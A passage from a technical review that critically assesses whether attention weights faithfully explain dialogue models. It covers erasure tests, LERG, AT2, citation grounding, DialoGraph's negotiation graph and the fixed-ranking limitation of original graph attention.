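| ReCoSa, highest head | 29.9 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 22.6 |

The figures support a weaker claim than Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the turns their model, ReCoSa, detects are "highly coherent" with human judgement. Plain similarity to the last turn did better than any of ReCoSa's heads at finding a single related turn. ReCoSa's best heads did better on longer lists, but only by about two percentage points, and the students had not marked roughly three quarters of the turns in its top three. Zhang and colleagues don't give the score of a random ranking.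 ReCoSa's top ten included over 95 per cent of the related turns, but no conversation had more than 15 turns, so any top ten would cover most of the conversation.

They also measured how far back the attention reached. The students' labels scored 0.399, ReCoSa 0.477 and HRAN 0.291, so ReCoSa's score was closer to the students'. But equal weights on all turns always score 0.5 by the same formula, and that is also closer to the students' score than HRAN's was. ReCoSa's score could therefore come from spreading attention widely, without finding the distant turns that matter.

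Even perfect agreement with the students would only show that the weights are plausible. The students judged which turns were related to a human agent's reply, and nobody deleted a turn to see whether the model's own reply changed. The paper's heat maps have the same limitation. In one, a customer asks about a pending return, and the model gives more weight to the turns that mention the return than to the agent's request to wait. Those weights look sensible, but the model could have based its reply on something else.

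Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Interpretability of Dual-Encoder Models for Dialogue Response Suggestions*, worked on a system that chooses a reply from a list. One encoder processes the conversation, another processes each candidate reply, and the system picks the candidate that matches best. Li and colleagues added attention weights over the words in the conversation and the replies, then made two changes to make the weights clearer. They added the original word vectors back to the encoder's output, because the encoder mixes information from different words. They also penalised the model if low-weight words still carried information about the correct reply.

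Attention clearly helped the system choose replies. On technical-support conversations with 1,000 candidates, it ranked the right one first 15.9 per cent of the time with attention and 7.6 per cent without. The evidence for interpretability is much weaker, consisting of heat maps for one conversation about unfair friends. Without the penalty, the map emphasised words such as "excelling". With it, the map emphasised words closer to those Li and colleagues expected, such as "nerd" and "friends". But if the model without the penalty did rely on "excelling", its map was the faithful one. Li and colleagues left a more rigorous evaluation to future work. Given their penalty, an obvious test is to delete the low-weight words and check that the ranking of the candidates hardly changes.

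### How much replies depend on the history

People who use a heat map over earlier turns to explain a reply assume that the model uses those turns. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption by changing the conversation history in ten ways. Five changes affected whole turns: keeping only the last turn, dropping the first, dropping the last, shuffling the turns and reversing their order. The other five affected the words inside every turn: dropping 30 per cent of them, dropping all the verbs, dropping all the nouns, shuffling the words and reversing their order.

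The researchers trained three kinds of model on intact conversations: a recurrent network, a recurrent network with attention, and a small transformer with two layers of two heads. They then measured how much each change raised the perplexity of the human reply, which is a measure of how poorly a model predicts the text. A perplexity of 30 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words.

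The table gives the original perplexity and some of the increases. In each cell, the first figure is for the recurrent model with attention and the second is for the transformer.

| Dataset | Original perplexity | Only last turn kept | Turns shuffled | Words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog (everyday talk) | 29.65 / 28.73 | +4.76 / +3.28 | +2.54 / +0.82 | +2.82 / +0.15 |
| Persona Chat (small talk) | 42.90 / 40.78 | +4.44 / +1.90 | +6.70 / +1.22 | +2.03 / +0.01 |
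| MutualFriends (finding a shared friend) | 10.60 / 10.63 | +32.13 / +20.11 | +1.24 / +1.06 | +2.35 / +0.07 |
| bAbI (restaurant booking) | 1.06 / 1.07 | +9.14 / +4.06 | +41.21 / +0.38 | +0.25 / +0.00 |

Most of the increases in perplexity are small. On DailyDialog, dropping the first turn raised the perplexity of both models by only about 0.3. In a conversation in a clothes shop, the recurrent model with attention still replied "How much is it?" when the words within every earlier turn were shuffled. Some increases are large, though. Speakers looking for a mutual friend need facts from earlier turns, and the models predicted much worse without them.

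Attention weights always sum to one, so a heat map will make some turn look important even if the model nearly ignores them all. If deleting the first turn barely changes the prediction, a dark mark on that turn isn't evidence that the reply depended on it. This is an inference from the results of Sankar and colleagues, who did not examine the weights themselves. It applies more to deletions than to shuffling, because a model that ignores word order may still use the words of a turn, and a heat map could correctly highlight them.

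Attention increased the use of the conversation history. On DailyDialog, keeping only the last turn raised perplexity by 4.76 in the recurrent model with attention and by 1.70 in the one without.

Average perplexity can hide strong effects on a few words. Suppose that every reply has 20 words, and that in one reply out of 20, deleting the first turn cuts the probability of the most important word, such as the day of an appointment, from 0.5 to 0.005. Perplexity over the whole dataset then rises by only about 1.2 per cent, from 29.65 to about 30.0. Sankar and colleagues found an increase of about this size when they dropped the first turn on DailyDialog. Perplexity is also measured on the human reply, and the model's own reply might depend on the history differently.

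Some insensitivity to the history is appropriate, too. Zhou, Li and Li (2021), in *Learning from Perturbations*, note that many human replies, such as "I don't know", fit almost any conversation. They trained models to favour replies that become much less likely when the history is damaged. On DailyDialog, this increased the average rise in a transformer's perplexity after such damage from 2.71 to 3.69. The difference is uncertain, because the standard deviations over five runs were 1.18 and 1.65, and the training used the same kinds of damage as the test. Still, it suggests that ordinary training is part of why models neglect the history.

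The experiment also fails Madsen and colleagues' condition of validity, since the models were not trained on damaged histories. This casts doubt on large increases in perplexity, which the unfamiliar text itself may have caused, but it casts much less doubt on small increases.

### Explaining replies by removing words

Tuan and colleagues' method, LERG (local explanation of response generation), measures the effect of removing words and does not use attention weights. It takes the reply that a person gave, removes random sets of words from the message, and records how the model's probability for each word of the reply changes. In the better of its two versions, the score of message word i for reply word j is

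Φᵢⱼ = average over S of [ log P(yⱼ | S and xᵢ) − log P(yⱼ | S) ]

where xᵢ is the message word, yⱼ is the reply word, S is a random selection of the other message words, and the model also sees the reply up to yⱼ. The result is a grid like an attention heat map, with a number for each pair of words.

The logarithm makes words with different starting probabilities comparable. Suppose that removing a message word lowers the probability of one reply word from 0.8 to 0.4 and that of another from 0.02 to 0.002. The first probability fell further in absolute terms, but LERG gives the message word a larger score for the second reply word (2.3 against 0.7) because that word's probability fell by a factor of ten rather than two.

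All the scores for a reply add up to approximately

log P(reply | message) − log P(reply without the message)

so if the message has no influence on the reply, the scores total about zero. Attention weights total one in either case.

Tuan and colleagues ran both kinds of erasure test on two GPT-type models trained on DailyDialog, measuring the perplexity of the reply. They call the tests necessity (removing the highest-scoring words) and sufficiency (keeping only those words). The better version of LERG beat its closest competitor, a method based on the Shapley value (a way of dividing credit among the members of a team), by 12.8 per cent on necessity and 5.1 per cent on sufficiency. Both tests favour methods that compute their scores by removing words, as these two do.

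Tuan and colleagues included attention as a baseline in a user study. For each of 200 conversations, they showed crowd workers only the fifth of the message's words that a method ranked highest, and asked them to pick the real reply from four candidates. Workers were right 34.75 per cent of the time with words chosen by attention, 36.15 per cent with random words, 42.52 per cent with gradients and 56.03 per cent with LERG. With 600 answers per method, the gap between attention and random words is well within chance, so attention did not help in this test.

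The study tests whether the chosen words are informative to people, not whether they are faithful to the model. The failure is still notable because people expect a heat map to pick out informative words. Tuan and colleagues say that attention can already find direct word-to-word matches. They illustrate LERG with less direct links, such as one between a request to "reduce the price of gasoline" and a reply that calls the subject a "hot potato".

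### Changing the weights while a model translates

Translation is the task closest to dialogue in which researchers have directly tested attention weights during generation. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, used recurrent models with a single attention head, so each output word had one set of weights. They altered the weights in three ways: setting the largest weight to zero, making all the weights equal, and shuffling them so that a different source word had the largest weight. Their faithfulness measure is the share of output words that change under all three alterations.

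In Czech–English translation, 78 per cent of content words (such as nouns and verbs) changed, but only 33 per cent of function words (such as "of" and "the") did. The German–English figures were almost the same. A breakdown by part of speech gives lower shares for most content words, including 64 per cent for Czech–English nouns, so the 78 per cent is best taken as approximate. The gap arises mainly because the decoder can usually predict function words from the text it has already produced. It can sometimes predict content words this way too. In one example, the attention for "century" was on the Czech word for "hundred", but the model still produced "century" when the Czech word had no weight.

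Moradi and colleagues then continued training with an extra objective that rewarded the model when altering the attention weights made its original output less likely. The Czech–English scores rose to 89 per cent for content words and 82 per cent for function words, and translation quality improved slightly. Making the attention sparser roughly halved a measure of how spread out the weights were, but the score for content words fell to 73 per cent and the score for function words stayed at 33 per cent.

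The measure shows whether an output word depends on the attention weights in general, but not whether the source word with the largest weight caused it, because equal or shuffled weights disturb every source word's contribution at once. The extra training also optimised the model for the same changes used in the test. The most useful finding for dialogue is the contrast between kinds of words. A reply is less tied to its input than a translation is, so even more of its words may come from the decoder rather than the input. Moradi and colleagues expected larger models to be less faithful for this reason, but they did not test dialogue models or transformers.

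### Learning which heads to use

Attention heads are not always equally informative, though averaging attention over all of them assumes that they are. In an example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, uses a report on a football match to answer a question about the length of a player's field goals. One head in layer 19 puts large weights on the three correct distances, while two heads in other layers favour unrelated parts of the text.

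Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient for each head. The score of a source s, which may be a word, a sentence or a whole passage, is

score(s) = Σ θₗₕ Aₗₕ(s)

where Aₗₕ(s) is the attention mass that head h of layer l puts on the source, averaged over the words of the output, and θₗₕ is the head's coefficient. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove random sets of sources from training examples and measure how the probability of the model's original output changes. They then choose the coefficients that best predict those changes. Scoring a new output needs no further removals, because the model has already computed the weights.

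This can reverse a ranking. Suppose one head gives turn A 0.6 and turn B 0.1, and another gives A 0.1 and B 0.5. The plain averages are 0.35 for A and 0.30 for B. If the removals show that the second head is much more informative, the coefficients might be 0.1 and 0.9. The scores are then 0.15 for A and 0.46 for B.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran an erasure test and also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. The second test is close to the agreement condition in Madsen and colleagues' definition of faithfulness. AT2 performed about as well as methods that remove sources separately for every output, with a fraction of the computation. It worked even where plain averaging was quite inaccurate. In a question-answering task, removing the parts of the context with low scores also improved the answers.

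This is the best evidence so far that attention weights in fairly recent language models contain usable information about what an output depended on. But finding which heads provide that information requires removing sources, so an uncalibrated heat map doesn't have the same support. The tests covered source documents and the reasoning a model writes before its answer, but the same procedure could treat each turn of a conversation as a source. It would have trouble with the customer who states her budget in two turns, because it adds the scores of separate sources, and a sum of two scores can't express that the reply changes only when both turns are removed.

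### Attention to cited passages

Some dialogue systems put numbered citations in their replies, which seem to show what a reply depended on. Pandya (2026), in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, examined whether these citations are genuine. He trained six models with 250 million to 7 billion parameters to answer in English and Hindi from numbered passages. Three were Flan-T5 models, which have a separate encoder and decoder. The others, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Mistral, process the passages and the reply as one sequence.

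For the Flan-T5 models, Pandya measured the average attention weight on the words of the cited passage. He also deleted the passage and counted how many citations to it disappeared. The table compares the models before training and after the last training stage.

| Model | Attention before | Attention after | Citations lost before | Citations lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Base | 0.017 | 0.019 | 65% | 89% |
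| Flan-T5-Large | 0.030 | 0.022 | 66% | 91% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.003 | 0.026 | 96% | 81% |

In the Large model, attention to the cited passage fell while the citations became more dependent on it, and the opposite happened in the XL model. Someone who judged the training by attention alone would reach the wrong conclusion about both models. The weights are also hard to interpret, since equal attention over an input of 50 tokens would give each token only 0.02. Pandya compares the weights across stages of training, but not with those on passages that the model did not cite.

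He reports an attention score of zero for the other three models because they have no separate attention from decoder to encoder, so the zero means only that the measure does not apply. These models still attend from the reply to the passages through self-attention, and a researcher could measure those weights.

In the deletion test, before training, 77 per cent of Mistral's citations disappeared when the passage was deleted. After training none did, although Mistral still scored well for citing the right passage. It had apparently learned where to put a citation without needing the source. Gemma also scored zero, but it wrote no correct citations on the examples in this test, so its score is weak evidence about whether its citations are genuine.

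Pandya suggests that a separate encoder and decoder help a model keep its citations tied to their sources, but his results for Llama weaken this explanation. Llama has the same general design as Mistral and Gemma, yet after training, 63 per cent of its citations still disappeared when the passage was removed.

The deletion test also has a weakness, because removing passage 2 removes the number 2 from the input. A model that merely copies the available numbers would therefore lose the citation too. A stricter test would keep the number, change a fact in the passage, and check whether the same fact changes in the reply.

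## Did graph attention make a negotiation system interpretable?

A heat map over earlier turns can show which turn a model attended to, but not what about that turn mattered. In *DIALOGRAPH*, Joshi, Balachandran and colleagues (2021) tried to fill this gap by applying attention to named bargaining moves, such as proposing a price or mentioning a relative. Their system, DialoGraph, plays the seller in an online sale. They argue that its graph attention captures the pragmatic structure of a negotiation (how the speakers' moves depend on one another) and so gives developers an "interpretable interface" that a transformer's self-attention lacks.

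### The conversations and their labels

Joshi and colleagues used CraigslistBargain, a set of 6,682 typed conversations in which pairs of crowd workers bargained over goods advertised on Craigslist. Each buyer had a private target price. The conversations average about nine turns.

Rules from earlier studies assign each turn one of 14 dialogue acts and any number of 21 strategies, three on average. Ten of the acts describe what a speaker says, such as asking a question, agreeing or making a counter-offer, and four describe actions such as accepting an offer. For example, if a buyer says good morning, explains that his brother ruined his old kit and asks for a new one at $10, the dialogue act is an introduction, and the strategies include proposing a price, using informal language and mentioning family.

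Several of the most common strategies are just categories of words. The label for "I" and other first-person singular words occurs 26,121 times in the training conversations, compared with 8,449 for proposing a price, 201 for family and 149 for friends. A seller would learn little about bargaining from a large attention weight on "I", even if the weight were faithful.

### From strategies to a reply

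DialoGraph builds a graph with one node for each strategy used in each turn, so informal language in turn 3 and informal language in turn 5 are separate nodes. An edge runs from each node to every node in later turns, and nodes in the same turn are not connected. If turn 1 contains a greeting and informal language, turn 2 contains positive sentiment, and turn 3 contains a price proposal and a mention of family, the graph has five nodes and eight edges.

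A graph attention layer updates each node from the nodes that have edges leading to it. A pooling layer then clusters nodes that occur in similar contexts, ranks the clusters, and keeps the top 80 per cent as the nodes of a smaller graph. DialoGraph does this twice, so an average graph of 21 nodes shrinks to about 17 and then 14. After each pooling step, it summarises the remaining nodes by taking the mean and the maximum of each component of their vectors. It adds the summaries from the two steps and passes the result through further layers to get one vector for the whole strategy history. It uses a second graph of the same kind to get a vector for the history of dialogue acts.

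Separately, BERT encodes the text of each turn, and a recurrent network combines the turns into a text vector. The system predicts the next strategies from the strategy vector alone. It uses all three vectors to predict how well the seller will do and to write the reply, which the decoder, another recurrent network, produces one word at a time. The text represents prices as fractions of the listing price, so $35 for an item listed at $40 becomes 0.875.

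### Results against a transformer

Joshi and colleagues built several versions of the system that differed only in how they encoded the strategies and dialogue acts. The transformer version is the most informative comparison because it has self-attention. The others used a recurrent network or finite-state transducers, a kind of state machine taken from the best earlier system for this task.

| Measure | State machine | Recurrent network | Transformer | DialoGraph |
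|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next strategies, macro F1 | 17.6 | 23.2 | 26.3 | 26.1 |
| Next strategies, micro F1 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 34.1 |
| Next dialogue act, macro F1 | 20.6 | 33.0 | 32.5 | 33.4 |
| Similarity of replies to human ones | 27.0 | 22.8 | 27.7 | 28.1 |
| Outcome accuracy (%) | 42.3 | 47.9 | 53.7 | 53.1 |
| Sale price ratio with human buyers | 0.25 | −3.68 | −0.07 | 0.49 |

Macro F1 counts every strategy equally, while micro F1 gives more influence to common ones. DialoGraph scored two points higher on micro F1, and the two systems were nearly equal on macro F1. They also performed similarly at predicting the outcome, a task in which Joshi and colleagues divided the final prices into five classes of equal size. On these automatic measures, graph attention had at most a small advantage over self-attention.

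The larger difference came from a study in which crowd workers bargained with the systems. It produced 90 usable conversations, about 20 for each of five systems. The sale price ratio is

r = (sale price − buyer's target) / (listing price − buyer's target)

so it is 1 if the seller gets the full listing price and 0 if the buyer pays only the target. DialoGraph averaged 0.49 and the transformer version −0.07. Buyers also rated DialoGraph as more coherent (3.94 against 3.50 on a five-point scale) and very slightly more persuasive (3.58 against 3.50). Joshi and colleagues attribute the better price to persistence, because DialoGraph kept making new offers. Its conversations lasted 15.7 turns on average, compared with 11.4 for the transformer.

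Joshi and colleagues describe the difference in price as significant, but they don't report how much the ratio varied between conversations, and a few bad sales can change the average a lot. One item in their examples has a listing price of $40 and a target of $36, so selling it for $20 would give a ratio of −4. With 20 conversations per system, two or three sales like that would be enough to produce the whole gap between DialoGraph and the transformer. Ratios far below zero did occur, since the recurrent version averaged −3.68.

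Later work on the same data suggests that graph attention is not needed to predict the outcome. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Conversation Structure*, used the same five outcome classes. A transformer that read only the text predicted the correct class 54.1 per cent of the time, about as often as DialoGraph. Lu and colleagues had trained its BERT encoder further on the negotiation text, which gave it an advantage over DialoGraph, whose encoder Joshi and colleagues had left unchanged.

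Lu and colleagues then added two kinds of label learned without human annotation. They grouped similar turns into clusters, which served as rough dialogue acts, and used a statistical model to divide each conversation into stages. Ordinary transformers processed the two sequences of labels, and accuracy rose to 66.1 per cent. Most of the gain came from the clusters. On the development data, accuracy was 50.3 per cent with text alone, 60.2 with clusters, 51.7 with stages and 61.3 with both. Self-attention over a plain sequence was therefore enough to use the labels.

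These figures don't show whether DialoGraph is interpretable, because a system can bargain well or badly whether or not its attention weights reveal the reasons for its choices. The case for interpretability depends on what Joshi and colleagues found in the weights.

### What the weights seemed to show

Joshi and colleagues drew the attention weights for one conversation as arrows between strategies, with bolder arrows for larger weights. Turn 5 contained the first price proposal and an offer of something extra, labelled a trade-in. Both seemed to depend heavily on informal language in turn 3. Informal language in turn 5 seemed to depend on positive sentiment in turn 4, and they inferred that sellers become more informal when the other person is positive.

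Their main observation was that strategies used before the first price proposal lost nearly all their influence on strategies used after it. For example, the arrow from turn 4 to turn 6 had a value of only 0.01. They report seeing the same change in other conversations, but they don't say how many, or how often it failed to appear.

For another kind of evidence, Joshi and colleagues averaged the scores with which the pooling layers group strategies together and treated the result as a measure of association. Addressing a buyer's concern scored 0.71 with saying "please" and 0.18 with words of certainty. Negative sentiment scored 0.65 with proposing a price and 0.31 with trade-ins. They suggest that people who disagree more get better deals, and that people prefer to stay positive while offering something extra.

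Some of the scores behind these plausible explanations rest on very few examples. Hedging (the use of words such as "could") is most strongly associated with mentioning friends, at 0.62, but the training conversations contain only 149 mentions of friends. The scores also seem to depend on which strategy one starts from. Negative sentiment has a score of 0.65 with proposing a price, yet the strategies listed as highly associated with proposing a price are trade-ins and gratitude, at only 0.52 and 0.50. Another possibility is that the list leaves out some strategies. Since every turn is already labeled, a developer could count how often two strategies occur close together and compare those counts with the pooling scores to see whether the network had learned anything more.

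### Agreement with an earlier study of bargaining

The best support for Joshi and colleagues' reading is that it fits earlier research. Zhou, He and colleagues (2019), in *A Dynamic Strategy Coach for Effective Negotiation*, built a program that suggests tactics to human sellers while they bargain. It includes a simple classifier that predicts from the tactics used so far whether the seller will get a good deal. Because bargaining often begins with small talk, Zhou and colleagues counted tactics used before the first price proposal separately from those used after it.

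The two stages differed greatly. The classifier was right 83 per cent of the time. Removing the counts from before the first price lowered its accuracy by 2 percentage points, and removing the later counts lowered it by 24. Some tactics were also linked to opposite outcomes in the two stages. Informal language went with better deals for the seller before the first price (a coefficient of 0.39) and worse ones afterwards (−0.39). Negative sentiment had almost no association with the outcome before the first price (−0.05), but went with better deals for the seller after it (0.61).

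Zhou and colleagues had already found, using a different method, that the first price proposal is a turning point, so the pattern in DialoGraph's weights is less likely to be meaningless. But they measured how tactics relate to the final price, while DialoGraph's weights are supposed to show how earlier strategies affect later ones. Friendly talk about a bicycle might not affect its price but still influence what the seller says next.

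The agreement is also less independent than it looks. Zhou and colleagues chose the first price as the dividing line before they fitted their classifier, so they did not discover it in the data. Both groups used CraigslistBargain, and Joshi and colleagues took their strategies from the same line of research. At most, the agreement shows that DialoGraph's weights match a real pattern in how people bargain, which they could do without explaining any particular prediction.

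### Small weights and rescaled weights

The value of 0.01 has a more basic problem. The objections from here on are inferences from the published design, not from experiments on the trained system.

The values in the drawing are not attention weights. Joshi and colleagues rescaled the weights on the edges leading into each node:

displayed value = (weight − smallest weight) / (largest weight − smallest weight)

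They did this because a node with many incoming edges has smaller weights than a node with few, and they wanted to compare rankings. The method preserves the ranking of the weights but removes information about their sizes. Three weights of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 are nearly equal, yet they become 1, 0.33 and 0. If a node has only two incoming edges, the drawing gives one of them 1 and the other 0 unless their weights are equal.

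A displayed value of 0.01 therefore means that a weight is close to the smallest one at that node, which may not be close to zero. Suppose a node has 21 incoming edges with weights from 0.040 to 0.056. An edge displayed as 0.01 then has a weight of about 0.0402, or 72 per cent of the largest. If the weights ran from 0.001 to 0.400, an edge displayed as 0.01 would have a weight of about 0.005, and its influence might be very low. The drawing looks the same in both cases, so it can't support the conclusion that earlier strategies stop mattering after the first price. The original weights could support that conclusion, at least as a description of what the network attends to.

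Even a real drop in the weights could have more than one cause. In the original form of graph attention, the ranking of neighbours is the same for every node in a layer (explained in the section on whether graph attention weights are faithful). If price proposals happen to rank high, every later strategy will tend to give the first proposal a large weight. All the earlier strategies must then lose weight, whether or not the negotiation has entered a new stage. The drop could also come from a general preference for recent turns. Comparing edges that span the same number of turns in conversations with and without a price proposal in between could rule that out.

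### What the graph adds

Joshi and colleagues attribute the interpretable interface to structural attention, but their graph has very little structure. Their largest graph has 86 nodes, and their highest edge count is 3,589. If both figures belong to the same conversation, about 98 per cent of all possible pairs of nodes are connected, and the unconnected pairs are within a single turn. The edges record little beyond which strategy came first. They do not show that one turn answers another or that a counter-offer responds to a particular price.

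The causal mask in a transformer that generates text already imposes nearly the same restriction. If DialoGraph has learned how strategies depend on one another, that information must be in its weights, as it would be in a transformer, because the edges don't contain it.

The two systems did attend to different things. DialoGraph had a separate node for each strategy, while the transformer received one vector per turn that marked each strategy as present (1) or absent (0). When a turn contained a price proposal, informal language and a mention of family, the transformer's weights could mark the turn as important but could not distinguish the three strategies. DialoGraph's weights could, and this may entirely explain why its interface was more readable. A transformer that received each strategy as a separate token would have the same labels on its weights, and it would need little compute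 because an average graph would take only about 21 tokens.

So Joshi and colleagues may be right that DialoGraph's weights are easier to read than their transformer's, but their comparison does not show that graph attention is the reason.

### From the weights to the prediction

DialoGraph's weights also describe only part of how a strategy affects a prediction. A large weight from informal language to a price proposal means that informal language contributed to the vector for the price proposal. It doesn't show how much either one contributed to predicting the next strategies, because the network first summarises all the nodes by their mean and maximum.

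Ignoring the clusters, suppose a graph has three nodes, and one component of their vectors is 0.2 for a greeting, 0.5 for hedging and 2.0 for a price proposal. The mean is 0.9 and the maximum is 2.0, so the price proposal dominates both, even if it received no attention weight from any other strategy. A drawing of the weights would then make it look unimportant to the rest of the conversation, although it affected the summary more than the other two nodes together.

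The clusters make the weights even harder to interpret. After the first pooling step, the nodes are mixtures of several strategies, so the next layer's weights no longer correspond to individual named strategies.

The strategy graph is only one of three inputs DialoGraph uses to generate its reply, and the text vector may contain much of the same information. Removing the strategy graph and retraining the system lowered the similarity of its replies to human ones from 27.4 to 26.8. The original trained system might depend on the graph more than this drop suggests, just as Vashishth and colleagues' classifier of Yelp reviews depended on attention weights that it could have learned to do without. Still, a developer who wants to know why DialoGraph made a certain offer cannot assume that the strategy graph explains it.

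### Tests that would check the reading

Joshi and colleagues did not test whether the weights are faithful, although their design makes one such test unusually easy. The model predicts the next strategies from the strategy vector alone, so any effect of the history on that prediction must pass through the graph. A researcher could delete the earlier strategy with the largest weight and check whether this changes the prediction more than deleting a random one does.

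An even more direct test of the claim about the first price is to delete every strategy before that price and see whether the predictions for later turns change. If they hardly change, Joshi and colleagues were right about the network, whatever the problems with their drawing. The usual objection to erasure, that it creates inputs unlike those in training, is weaker here. DialoGraph learns from graphs of many sizes, and some buyers name a price in their opening message, so a graph that begins with a price proposal would not be unusual input.

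Giving every edge into a node the same weight would show whether the predictions depend on differences between the weights. Training a transformer on separate strategies would show whether the graph matters or only the labels on its nodes.

The DialoGraph paper also lacks a user study of the strategy graph. The buyers in the human evaluation rated the system's replies but never saw the graph. Researchers could show the graph to developers and ask them to predict how DialoGraph would respond if, say, the buyer had not been polite. They could then compare these predictions with those of developers who had seen only the conversation. Mayne and colleagues used this kind of prediction test on written explanations.

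### Later systems built on strategy graphs

The idea that graphs make dialogue systems interpretable spread without much evidence for it. Joshi and colleagues started from the hypothesis that graph networks can be interpretable and also represent complex patterns. The survey *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (2024) presents this combination as a general advantage of graph networks and gives DialoGraph as an example.

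In *EmoDynamiX*, Wan, Labeau and Clavel (2024) present a system that chooses a strategy for supporting someone in distress, such as reassurance or a suggestion. They object that simple summaries like DialoGraph's mean and maximum hide how much each node contributed to the decision. They therefore added a node for the turn the system is about to take, with an edge from each of the previous five turns. The classifier uses this node's final vector together with an encoding of the text. A separate parser predicts the discourse relations, such as comment and elaboration, that link the earlier turns to one another.

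This design brings the attention weights closer to the decision, and it also performed better. On a set of 1,300 emotional-support conversations, the full system had a macro F1 of 27.7. Replacing the special node with a mean-and-maximum summary lowered this to 25.5, slightly below the 25.7 of a version with no graph, in which emotions and strategies were only tags in the text. On a smaller set of counselling sessions, the full system scored 27.9, the mean-and-maximum version 24.7 and the version with no graph 27.0. The more readable design therefore did not lower performance, at least in this task. Using discourse relations instead of linking the turns in order added about one point on each dataset.

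Wan and colleagues then used the weights to explain a decision. In their example, a user's mood changed from frustration to joy, and the human supporter responded with reassurance. In the network's deeper layers, the special node gave more weight to the user's emotions, especially the frustration, and less to the strategies used earlier. Wan and colleagues interpreted each node's weight as its contribution to the decision.

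That is more reasonable than it would be for DialoGraph, but there are still gaps. The network computes value vectors for emotions and strategies with different learned matrices, so equal weights need not mean equal contributions. In the deeper layers, the node for frustration also contains information from other turns. The text encoder also passes a representation of the whole conversation directly to the classifier, which could have chosen reassurance without using the graph much. The F1 comparisons show that the graph is useful on average, but showing that the node with the largest weight was the reason for a particular choice would require removing that node.

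Wan and colleagues also looked at the system's most common disagreements with the human supporters. In these cases, the emotion with the largest weight was "neutral" more often than its overall share of about 59 per cent would suggest. They concluded that strategies are easier to predict when the user expresses a clear emotion. Comparing against the overall share is better than reading a single example, but it would be more useful to compare against the cases where the system agreed with the supporter. If neutral turns get the largest weight just as often there, the weights don't help explain why the system and the supporter disagreed.

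Singh (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Strategy*, also applied graph attention to negotiation, but with a graph of only two nodes, one for each negotiator. Each node has features such as the negotiator's priorities and what they will get if the talks fail. There is little to learn from attention weights between two nodes, so Singh instead interpreted a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each turn from the text and the graph. The gate averaged 0.73 in negotiations over camping supplies and 0.97 in a simpler task of dividing books, hats and balls. Singh took the first figure to mean that the system relied about 73 per cent on language and 27 per cent on strategy.

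The published formula doesn't support this. The gate would divide the influence between text and graph if the network computed

z × text + (1 − z) × graph

but Singh's network first combines the text and the graph into one vector and then multiplies the whole vector by z. If text contributes 2.0 to some component and the graph contributes 1.0, a gate of 0.73 turns these into 1.46 and 0.73. Text still supplies two thirds of the total, as it would with any other value of z. The gate controls how strong the combined signal is at each turn, and its value says nothing about the balance between the two sources. Singh did not compare the system with a version that had no graph, so the accuracy figures do not reveal that balance either.

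## Are graph attention weights faithful to the network that computes them?

Joshi and colleagues read DialoGraph's attention weights as showing which earlier strategies each bargaining strategy depends on. But DialoGraph uses the original form of graph attention, which is poorly suited to expressing such dependencies. Brody, Alon and Yahav proved in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (2021) that a single attention head of this kind ranks neighbours in the same order whichever node is attending.

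### A fixed ranking of neighbours

The proof follows directly from the scoring function. If a₁ and a₂ are the halves of the learned vector a that go with the attending node i and the neighbour j, the score is

sᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU( a₁ · W hᵢ + a₂ · W hⱼ ) = LeakyReLU( pᵢ + rⱼ )

where pᵢ depends only on the attending node and rⱼ only on the neighbour. When node i compares its neighbours, it adds the same pᵢ to each of them. LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, so the neighbour with the largest r always gets the largest weight. The attending node affects only how evenly the weights are spread.

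Suppose a negotiation contains three earlier strategies with r values of 2, 1 and 0, and that two strategies in turn 5 attend to them. The p values are 1 for a price proposal and −3 for informal language. Leaving out the weight each node gives itself, the attention weights are:

| Attending strategy | Informal language, turn 3 (r = 2) | Positive sentiment, turn 4 (r = 1) | Greeting, turn 1 (r = 0) |
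|---|---|---|---|
| Price proposal (p = 1) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Informal language (p = −3) | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

In the first row the sums are 3, 2 and 1, and LeakyReLU doesn't change them. In the second row they are −1, −2 and −3, and LeakyReLU shrinks them to −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6, which brings the weights closer together. The weights stay in the same order for every value of p.

The correction, called GATv2, moves one operation:

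sᵢⱼ = a · LeakyReLU( W [hᵢ ‖ hⱼ] )

LeakyReLU now acts on each component of the combined vector before the network sums the components with weights a. The attending node can therefore push some components above zero, where a neighbour's contribution counts in full, and others below zero, where it counts for a fifth. In an example with two components and a = (1, 1), the price proposal contributes (3, −3), informal language (−3, 3), positive sentiment (1, 0) and the greeting (0, 1). When the price proposal attends, positive sentiment scores 4 − 0.6 = 3.4 and the greeting scores 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. When informal language attends, the two scores are swapped. In the original version, which sums the components before applying LeakyReLU, all four scores are 1.

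Brody and colleagues built a task to show the difference between original graph attention and GATv2. Half the nodes in a graph have a letter and a number, the other half have only a letter, and the network must find each missing number by matching letters. The nodes without numbers all have the same neighbours, but each needs the number from a different one. Original graph attention with one head could not learn even the training examples. With eight heads it learned those but did poorly on new graphs, while GATv2 with one head was always right, even with 100 letters.

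The theorem is about what a network can compute. A fixed ranking could still be faithful, because the weights are the ones the network used. But the theorem does rule out the common interpretation that a large weight shows a special connection between two strategies. If a head gives a large weight from informal language to a price proposal, it may just rank informal language high for every strategy.

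### What this means for DialoGraph

In DialoGraph, strategies in the same turn share the same earlier neighbours. Yet Joshi and colleagues report that in some conversations, different strategies within a turn depended on different earlier ones. If "depended on" means "gave the largest weight to", a single head of the original graph attention cannot produce this pattern in the first layer, because the earlier strategy with the largest weight for a price proposal also has the largest weight for informal language in the same turn.

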